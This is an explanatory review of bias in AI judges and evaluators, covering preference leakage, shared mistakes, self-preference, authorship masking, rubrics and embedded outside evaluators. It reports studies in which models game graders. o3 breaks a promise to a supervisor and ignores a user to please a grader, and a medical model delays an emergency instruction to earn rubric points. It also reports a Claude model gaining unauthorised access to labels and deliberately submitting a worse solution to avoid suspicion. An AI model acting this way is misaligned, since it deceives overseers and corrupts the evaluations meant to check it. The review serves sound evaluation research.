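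An adjudicator who treated a patient can recognise the case and withdraw, but the judges in these experiments could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to do so, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, about the same as guessing or worse. A small text classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student out of three 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teacher. Excluding judges with a stake therefore requires records of which models were trained on which data, rather than the judges' own reports.

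Evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. The team compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which the team treats as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher under the GPT-4 judge, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. With four models, such small shifts could easily be due to chance.

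### Judges that make the same mistakes

A rule that excludes graders by lineage requires training records, which most developers keep private. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures relatedness without those records, by how often two models make the same mistakes.

Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated.

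Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. When both are wrong, they will choose the same wrong option a third of the time, which is 3% of all questions. Their expected agreement is therefore 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, but it also works with the chosen answers alone.

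The team tested nine judges and 39 candidates on 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subjects. Each candidate answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The team used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the similarity scores and the true accuracy. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51% correct and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. The pattern also extended across model families. Every judge gave higher scores to candidates whose mistakes were more similar to its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

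Part of that correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. After the team controlled for the candidate's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

Shared mistakes probably explain this effect, without any favouritism. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will tend to pass wrong answers it would have given itself. It then overlooks the most failures in the candidate that shares the most mistakes with it. This is differential error, and a rule that only compares brand names would not prevent it. However, the study is correlational and did not vary a candidate's similarity to the judge to see whether the candidate's score changed.

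Comparing models' mistakes would be a useful test for excluding graders because outsiders can run it on models whose training is secret, but it may miss preference leakage. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and more on subjective ones. A student model could copy its teacher's tone and layout but not its factual errors, and multiple-choice questions would not detect that. A developer that wants to exclude related judges therefore needs both training records and a comparison of mistakes.

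Independent judges may also be getting scarcer. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A trial sponsor can usually find another cardiologist who has never met the patients, but a developer who wants a second frontier model as a judge has few to choose from, and those may make many of the same mistakes as the first.

### Judges that shaped the candidate

A judge that shares no lineage with a candidate can still acquire a stake through how its scores are used. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a team uses a judge's scores to choose a prompt or train a model, the judge becomes part of the intervention it was meant to measure. The same applies when a team informally compares two versions and keeps the one the judge scored higher.

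Their example is an AI scribe that writes notes of medical visits. One note omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge's rubric does not cover follow-up instructions. Suppose the team is choosing between two prompts for this scribe. Prompt A produces a serious error in 10% of notes, and the judge catches 90% of those errors, so it reports a rate of 9%. Prompt B produces a serious error in 12% of notes, but half of those errors are omissions that the judge overlooks, so it reports 6%. The team therefore keeps Prompt B, even though it produces more serious errors. Each further round of selection could make such omissions more common.

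AI graders could realistically miss omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite research in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact missing.

Two studies examined medical models trained on rubric scores. In one, judges using a rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without a rubric rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In the other, a model could delay the most important instruction, such as to call the emergency services, and recover the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

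Switching to a judge from another model family removes only part of the problem. In one cited study, a new prompt appeared to reduce unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, but by only 13.1 points when a judge from a different family scored it. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, which an overconfidence score would not show.

Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want a separate test for every change based on a judge's scores. The team should set the acceptance criteria beforehand, then compare the new version directly with the one it would replace, on sealed cases never used in development. The assessors should have had no part in developing the judge or selecting the new version, and should not know which system wrote an output or how the judge scored it.

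A team can easily undermine sealed cases by using them for selection. If it runs ten versions on the cases and releases the best, the winning score is no longer independent evidence. Regularly replacing the cases does not solve this by itself. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on cases that nobody used for selection, or on a protocol that limits how much feedback the team gets from repeated tests.

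One objection is cost, since developers adopted judges to avoid paying experts to read outputs. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose requiring more evidence for riskier changes. For a narrow change that is easy to reverse, a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release may be enough. A broad, high-risk change would need a prospective study in the clinic. They support their argument with examples and did not run an experiment. They found no prospective study that isolated the effect of training on a judge's labels instead of clinicians' labels and used clinical measures independent of that judge, so nobody knows how much harm this form of dependence does in practice.

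### Candidates that learn what graders reward

Unlike a drug, which cannot learn what an endpoint committee looks for, a language model can learn what its grader looks for, because in reinforcement learning the grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether such training makes a model follow its grader even against the wishes of its users or developers.

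This is difficult to observe directly, because trying to be helpful and trying to score well produce identical behavior whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change their beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

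The team ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a capability-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

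Late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 coding evaluations, the team also planted beliefs about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions of the model sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the model's preference changed comparatively little. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

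The researchers tested unfinished versions of one model and planted the beliefs themselves, so the numbers don't measure how often a released model behaves this way. In the early version, both sets of documents also cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

Still, the result shows that exclusion has limits. Replacing the training judge with an unfamiliar one removes the habits the candidate learned from that judge, but not a general tendency to work out what a grader rewards. In one transcript, which the team selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user. A test therefore also has to hide the grader's criteria from the candidate. Endpoint committees never needed that precaution, because the course of a disease does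 not depend on the committee's criteria.

### What developers disclose and control

Even when a judge has no tie to the candidate, the developer usually chooses the judge, writes its instructions and decides which scores to publish.

To check a score for the ties described above, a reader has to know which model graded which. The usual place to publish this is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks at release. The reporting list by Abou Mrad and colleagues is written for clinical judges but would suit a system card well. It covers the judge's exact version, full prompts, rubric and settings. When there are several judges, it also covers each one's role and model family, and how often they make the same errors.

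System cards do disclose some problems with graders. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. In one, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their output to it. In the other, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Such disclosures help readers assess the candidate, but they do not replace a list of judges, since a reader could know all this and still be unable to tell whether a closely related model had graded the candidate.

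Developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, which resemble those for a trial committee, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

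METR's six-member team can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic provides equipment and workspace and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with a pilot for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and the timing of publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task).

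| Term | Endpoint committee | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Sponsor pays | METR accepts none for risk assessments | None; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Access | Case files, with contents set by the charter | "Employee-like" | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Control of the result | Sponsor takes no part in verdicts | METR publishes, with no company veto | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on internal-only models |
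| Redaction | Staff remove clues to the treatment before review | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo Research's terms differ from Transluce's in length and scope. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

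Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A clinical trial sponsor that appoints its own adjudication committee has similar power.

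Clinical trials redact information before the verdict so that graders will be fair, whereas AI companies redact it after the verdict, to keep it from readers. The companies have good reasons for this, such as keeping dangerous details from criminals, but it lets the party under evaluation influence what the public learns. The evaluators' main protection is the right to disclose the redactions. Transluce can state publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

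METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on such terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's redaction rights did not prevent METR from publishing that disagreement.

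The evaluators have less authority than an endpoint committee, though. The committee's verdict replaces the site investigator's in the trial database, whereas METR's view on the threshold appears alongside Anthropic's own assessment, and readers have to weigh the two.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and tokens. An organisation that specialises in such assessments still depends on companies to grant it access for the next one. Apollo Research has also worked with OpenAI before, including on the reward-seeking study. The strictest standard for trial adjudicators allows them no other role in the trial, and a comparable rule for AI would at least call for scrutiny of an evaluator's earlier joint research with the developer. Such a rule would also exclude people who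 already know how these models behave.

An outside evaluator can have independent staff and still use a judge model that isn't independent. If it grades thousands of transcripts with a model related to the candidate, the judge's bias enters the report even though nobody involved has a stake in the company. The organisation and its judge model therefore need separate independence checks.

### When the excluded judge is the most capable

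The main objection to excluding related judges is that the best available judge is often the candidate itself or a model related to it. Clinical trials face a milder version of this problem, because the leading specialists in a disease may have advised the sponsor. The problem is more serious in AI because a weaker judge may be unable to tell whether a difficult answer is right.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) confirm this difficulty in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals spent about an hour per question writing 160 business and finance questions with reference answers. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The team excluded the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

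Five of the models then served as judges, picking the correct answer from pairs in which only one was right. The table gives their agreement with the human experts as Cohen's kappa, separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Had answered correctly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, own answer as reference | Had answered wrongly, human reference |
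|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was much worse at grading questions it could not answer itself. Even GPT-4o, the strongest model on the finance questions, answered only 68% of them correctly. A less capable judge gets more questions wrong, so excluding the best judge without changing anything else would probably make the grading worse.

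A correct reference answer largely removed the problem. Qwen 2.5 7B with a correct reference graded better than the far more capable GPT-4o without one. But when a judge used its own wrong answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts mostly fell further. Published benchmarks also contain wrong reference answers. For the 40 questions the team took from the existing benchmark, 15 of the reference answers, written by GPT-4, were wrong or inconsistent.

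Human-written references also reduced the bias that exclusion is meant to prevent. On average, judges passed more of their own wrong answers than of other models', and the gap was particularly large when they had no reference or had written it themselves. Whoever supplies the reference should therefore be independent of both the judge and the candidate.

People may not have to write the references themselves. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that humans had verified, and 0.69 with a human-written answer. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but the checker must still know the subject.

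Where no reference exists, a developer has to weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose a candidate related to the best judge fails 22% of its tasks, and an unrelated candidate fails 20%. If the best judge misses 20% of the related candidate's failures and 10% of the other's, the measured failure rates are 17.6% and 18%, which puts the worse candidate ahead. If a weaker judge, unrelated to either candidate, misses 35% of both candidates' failures, the measured rates are 14.3% and 13%. This order is correct, although the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.3.

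The smaller gap takes more data to detect. The weaker judge needs about 5,400 tasks per candidate for a gap of the expected size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 3,200 for a perfect judge. Adding tasks can make up for that weakness but can't correct the capable judge's bias.

The capable judge can still rank the candidates correctly when their failure rates are far apart. If the related candidate failed 40% of its tasks and the other 20%, the judge would report 32% and 18%. Its bias would shrink the gap but not change the ranking, and its competence might matter more than the weaker judge's neutrality.

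It also makes the strong assumption that the weaker judge misses the same share of each model's failures. Judges miss the most failures on questions they cannot answer, and one candidate may make more of its mistakes on those questions. Results from Goel and colleagues support this concern. After controlling for accuracy, the link between shared mistakes and a judge's scores was stronger for the smallest judges (0.60 to 0.65) than for those with 70 billion parameters or more (0.35 to 0.45). A small judge from another company can therefore be less neutral than it appears, and a developer should compare its mistakes with those of every candidate before relying on it.

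## Hiding who wrote the output

A developer who needs the most capable judge may have to use one that is related to a model being evaluated. The developer can still hide from the judge which model wrote each output, as trial staff hide which treatment a patient received.

A label or a trace can reveal who wrote an output. A label, such as a model's name in the judge's prompt, states the author directly. A trace is a feature of the text that could reveal the author, such as a favourite phrase or layout. In drug trials, the equivalent of a trace is a telltale side effect. O'Keeffe (2026) notes in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* that patients in trials of talking therapies can reveal their group by mentioning ideas they learned in treatment.

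The developer can easily remove the labels it added, but traces are harder to remove because they are part of the text the judge has to grade.

### How a label changes the score

Chae and colleagues measured how labels affected scores for the sets of story elements described earlier, which carry almost no writing style. Each of the ten models chose 20 ready-made sentences from a list of 200, and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. Each model first scored every selection three times without labels, rating qualities such as originality and coherence from 1 to 7. This produced 9,000 blind runs.

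Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The team therefore used a regression to adjust for how generous each judge was and how good each model's selections were, and estimated self-preference at 0.18 points.

Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections. On every quality, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Judging this poorly can look like self-preference, as guessing can. Without them, self-preference fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06, and the small bias against the judges' own selections appeared only in the originality scores.

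Excluding judges can change a result, so the team also analysed all ten, letting self-preference vary from judge to judge. The average was still 0.18, but its interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. Self-preference differed considerably between judges, so some may still favour their own output even if the average is near zero.

The team then tested the effect of labels. For each judge, it made 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. The judge scored each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false. With three repetitions, this took 4,800 runs.

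| Who made the selection | Average score, labelled as the judge's own | Average score, labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling a selection as the judge's own added about 0.4 points, regardless of who had made it. The true author made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence that judges ignore authorship, because the team had matched the pairs on the same judge's blind scores. That matching would have cancelled out any preference the judge had shown when blind.

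Six of the ten judges gave higher scores than they had blind when the output was labeled as their own, and lower scores when it was labeled as coming from "another language model". GPT-5.5 did not raise its scores for its own label, but it took off 0.34 points for the other one. Removing only the judge's own name and leaving its rivals' names would therefore not be enough.

A label can also raise some scores while lowering others. In a repeat of the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the judge's own label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

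Real model names also let reputation influence the evaluator. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then picked the best post for each title, with no labels, true labels or false labels. The table shows how often two of the models picked their own post.

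| Judge | No label | Own name on its post | Rival's name on its post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (labelled Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (labelled Claude) |

The Gemini judge marked down posts labeled with its own name, so self-preference cannot explain the pattern. The Claude judge still picked its own posts 54% of the time when they were labeled ChatGPT, which suggests that the Gemini label in particular caused its low figure in the table. The exact percentages are unreliable with only ten titles, but swings of 40 points are large enough to take seriously.

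A judge grading something it has just written can also identify the author from the conversation, even if the author isn't named. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared models' ratings of outputs with ratings of the same outputs without attribution. Ratings rose most when a model rated its own earlier output, in tests within one turn and across several turns. A developer can avoid this cue by starting a new conversation for grading and presenting the output as quoted material.

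### Why removing names is not enough

The blind result from Chae and colleagues is limited evidence that hiding authorship makes a judge fair, because their selections contained no sentences written by the models being judged. The selections still carried some trace of their source, and a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. But to use that trace, a judge would have had to notice which story elements each model tended to choose.

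Ordinary prose reveals much more about which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified which model wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Given only the first token, it was right about half the time. Related models were harder to tell apart, but the classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written an answer 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance.

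Hiding names also failed to produce neutral verdicts in a large medical comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study had 149 physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a specialised clinical tool, with names hidden and identical layouts. The three general models then judged the same pairs under the same blinding. Physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last for accuracy, with its losses exceeding its wins by 21 percentage points. As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.20, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse).

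Answer length, as well as traces, could be a reason. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter than its rival's in 83% of comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. A judge that scored shorter answers higher could favour GPT-5.5's without recognising them.

### Recognition and predictability

Research from 2024 offers two explanations of how traces could bias a judge. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models recognise their own writing and favour it. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 which of two news summaries they had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries best, while Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from the GPT models' summaries.

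The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to vary how well they recognised their own summaries. The models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with this ability. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation because the team changed recognition and observed how preference changed.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that judges prefer predictable text. According to the summary by G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, judges favour text with low perplexity whoever wrote it, and a model's own text has low perplexity for that model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

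perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token had a probability of one tenth, it is 10.

A judge model may favour its own answers because it recognises them or because it finds them more predictable. The developer has to disguise who wrote each answer if recognition causes the bias. If predictability causes it, the judge can also favour another model's answer because it resembles the judge's own, so the developer has to make all the answers about equally predictable to the judge.

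Later tests weakened the case that models can recognize who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 2,000 texts and then asked each model to pick the author of each text from a list. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and chance was 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these two families.

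*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding by Davidson and colleagues, in which models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought best. Other researchers have found that models recognize their own output more often than chance, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes whether they can do so as contested.

A false link between recognition and preference could also appear if a model picks the better summary when asked which one it wrote. Its answers about authorship and preference would then agree even if it could not recognise its own writing. The training experiment is harder to explain this way.

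When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary test with their correction, the excess preference for the judge's own worse summaries was negative for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on both news datasets. Better replacement summaries may account for some of this, but the result suggests that there may have been little self-preference to explain by recognition.

The evidence for predictability is more favourable but still incomplete. In *Who Judges Matters*, controlling for predictability removed most of the family effect. Chae and colleagues argue against this explanation because their judges did not prefer their own selections, which should have been the most familiar to them. But all the selections drew on the same ready-made sentences, shuffled into random order, so one model's selections could hardly be more predictable word for word than another's. This makes the experiment a better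 test of whether judges prefer familiar choices than of whether they prefer familiar wording.

Both explanations may be partly right. G. and Lindsey measured five models' uncertainty about the next token in answers written by themselves and by each other. Each model's uncertainty was lowest on its own text. In a comparison of model sizes, the effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

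G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. The model could often detect this, but it used a different internal mechanism from the one that made it more certain when reading its own text. A model may therefore react to its own writing without being able to report that it wrote it. They did not test whether this reaction changes a judge's scores.

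### What masking removes and what it damages

Deleting names and self-references is easy but leaves the writing style intact. When posts in the blog-post study were unlabelled, each judge still picked its own post 45% to 50% of the time. A fair judge choosing among equally good posts would pick its own about 33% of the time. The study used only ten titles, too few to tell whether the difference came from bias or from the quality of the posts.

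Uniform formatting makes the writer slightly harder to identify. When Sun and colleagues asked four open-weight models for plain text without lists or bold type, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger measures on answers from eight models of different families.

| What the classifier saw | Author identified |
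|---|---|
| Original answer | 81% |
| Opening and closing words and formatting removed | 72% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols removed as well | 67% |
| Answer paraphrased in full by a language model | 72% |
| Paraphrased in full, then stripped of all the features above | 56% |
| Chance | 12.5% |

Even after the strongest treatment, the classifier identified which model wrote an answer more than half the time. But it had trained on many answers from each model, and a judge may not be able to use the same clues. Masking is useful for grading to the extent that it reduces the judge's bias.

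Chen, Wang and colleagues found that having a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both models' answers in the same style reduced the judge's measured bias toward its own answers but did not eliminate it. Llama 3.1 8B originally gave its own answers a win rate 18.7 points higher than the gold judgment did. Rewriting the answers in an "attractive" style reduced that gap to 7.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, a humorous style reduced the gap from 8.4 points to 5.9.

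Paraphrase can also change the quality that the judge is supposed to grade. The team checked for this by comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, before and after rewriting, and found that they largely overlapped. This is a weak check because an embedding may barely change when a paraphraser alters a drug dose or drops the word "not". A paraphraser may also correct a candidate's mistake or clarify a muddled explanation, which would help the weaker writer most and hide a real difference between the candidates. If the evaluation grades clarity or tone, paraphrase removes much of what the judge should assess.

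A smaller edit does less damage. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had judges compare pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions, each with a short reason. Llama 3.3 70B replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. When the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, accuracy rose by 3 to 7 percentage points for four judges in an additional test.

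The edits do not seem to have worked by making the judge's answers worse. In 2,500 blinded comparisons, human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and edited versions. The edits also had less effect on judges that had written neither answer than on judges whose own answers were edited.

The benefit was modest and uneven. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, six of nine judges became more accurate overall, but DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 points. They also edited only the judge's answer and did not test editing both answers, although a developer running a real evaluation would have to treat all candidates alike.

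It is also unclear how much self-preference there was to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to the same reading-comprehension task, two of three judges had no excess preference for their own wrong answers, and the third, Llama 4 Scout, had an excess of 6.5 points. Some of the gain from synonyms may have come from making judges less likely to favor their own answers on questions that were hard for them.

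Mahbub and Feng tried to equalise style more thoroughly by asking each judge to rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own style. But the judges then became better at recognising their own answers, and more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The team concluded that, once the difference in style was gone, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Blinding cannot remove this bias, because a judge has to read an answer's content to grade it. An independent reference answer addresses the problem more directly.

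However, style had a separate effect. When the team swapped the reasoning, attaching the judge's to the rival's correct choice and the rival's to the judge's wrong choice, the three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice. They favoured their own reasoning even when it supported a choice they had originally rejected.

Masking is safest where a program can check that it changed nothing important. In a programming test, Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle the code, then ran the old and new versions on the same test cases and discarded the 2% whose output differed. Before restyling, Llama 3.3 70B preferred GPT-4o's correct solution to its own wrong one 39% of the time, and this rose to 50% afterward. Llama 3.1 70B's rate stayed at 37%.

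### Testing whether the blinding held

A trial can report that its assessors were blinded even if many of them worked out which treatment patients received. O'Keeffe reviewed 52 recent trials of psychological treatments, of which 44 reported blinded assessors. Only 27 of those explained how they maintained the blinding, and 12 tracked whether assessors stayed blinded. These trials had assessors record when they learned a patient's treatment, guess the treatment, or do both.

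Assessors' guesses about which treatment each patient received are a controversial test of blinding because they can reflect hunches about whether the new treatment works as well as lost blinding. An assessor may guess that every patient who improved had the new treatment. If it works, many of these guesses will be right even though nothing revealed who received it.

A developer can run the same test on a judge. After grading, the developer shows the judge each output again in a new conversation, exactly as it appeared during grading, and asks whether the judge wrote it. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of the result. In a yes-or-no version of the test by Bai and colleagues, each judge had written a tenth of the texts, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been 90% accurate. The judges averaged 82% on short texts and 72% on longer ones.

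A better measure compares how often the judge claims its own outputs with how often it claims other models' outputs:

recognition = P(claims output | judge wrote it) − P(claims output | another model wrote it).

A judge that cannot tell its own outputs from those of other models scores zero, whether it claims all of them, none of them or a random half as its own. But a small test that finds no recognition does not show that the blinding worked, because the margin of error is too wide. With 200 outputs from the judge and 200 from other models, and a judge that claims about half of each, the 95% interval is roughly 10 points either way.

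The developer also has to control for quality, because a judge that only recognises good answers can appear to recognise its own. Suppose 70% of the judge's own answers are good, compared with 40% of its rivals', and it labels every good answer as its own and every poor one as someone else's. It then labels 70% of its own answers and 40% of its rivals' as its own, which gives it a recognition score of 30 points. If the developer compares good answers only with good answers, and poor only with poor, the score falls to zero. The quality ratings should come from an answer key or from graders unrelated to the candidates.

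If the findings of G. and Lindsey apply to grading, a judge could fail to identify its own text in a large, quality-matched test and still respond to it differently. Training a classifier to identify the writer is a stricter test, because few usable traces remain if the classifier cannot beat chance. Few evaluations of ordinary prose would pass, since the classifier that Modarres and colleagues used was still far above chance after the heaviest masking they tried.

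The developer can instead test directly whether masking changes the scores. Suppose masking lowers a judge's average score for its own outputs from 8.0 to 7.2, while an unrelated judge's average for the same outputs falls from 7.5 to 7.3. The unrelated judge's drop suggests that masking lowered the quality of the outputs by about 0.2 points. The other 0.6 points of the first judge's drop probably came from its response to its own style. Mahbub and Feng made the same kind of comparison to check their synonym edits.

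If the two judges' scores fall equally, the judge suspected of self-preference may never have been biased, or the masking may have left the traces it responds to. The developer can find out which by measuring self-preference on the masked outputs against an outside standard of quality.

When an assessor in a trial learns a patient's treatment, another assessor can take over, as happened in 11 of the trials O'Keeffe reviewed. Two trials also recorded their interviews so that a new assessor could rate a masked recording. Replacing an AI judge is easier because the outputs are already stored. If a developer finds that masking has failed, an unrelated judge can grade all the outputs again.

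## Fixing the criteria before grading

A rubric written in advance, like a trial's charter, stops graders from changing the criteria to suit a result. A judge has less room for preference when checking whether an answer contains a comma than when deciding whether the answer is good. But the judge still decides whether each output meets the criterion, and it may be more lenient with its own.

### How often judges pass their own failures

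Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models from five families. Every model answered the same tasks and then judged all twelve models' answers, one criterion at a time. The basic measure is the overestimation rate:

*O*(judge, candidate) = (failed criteria that the judge passes) / (all criteria that the candidate failed).

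This is the share of missed failures, *m*, from the formula for reported failure rates given earlier. A high rate on a judge's own outputs may only mean that the judge is lenient with everyone, so the team divided it by the judge's rate for other families:

ratio = *O*(judge, its own outputs) / average *O*(judge, each unrelated model's outputs).

A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Family bias can be measured the same way, using the judge's pass rate for failures by other models in its family as the numerator.

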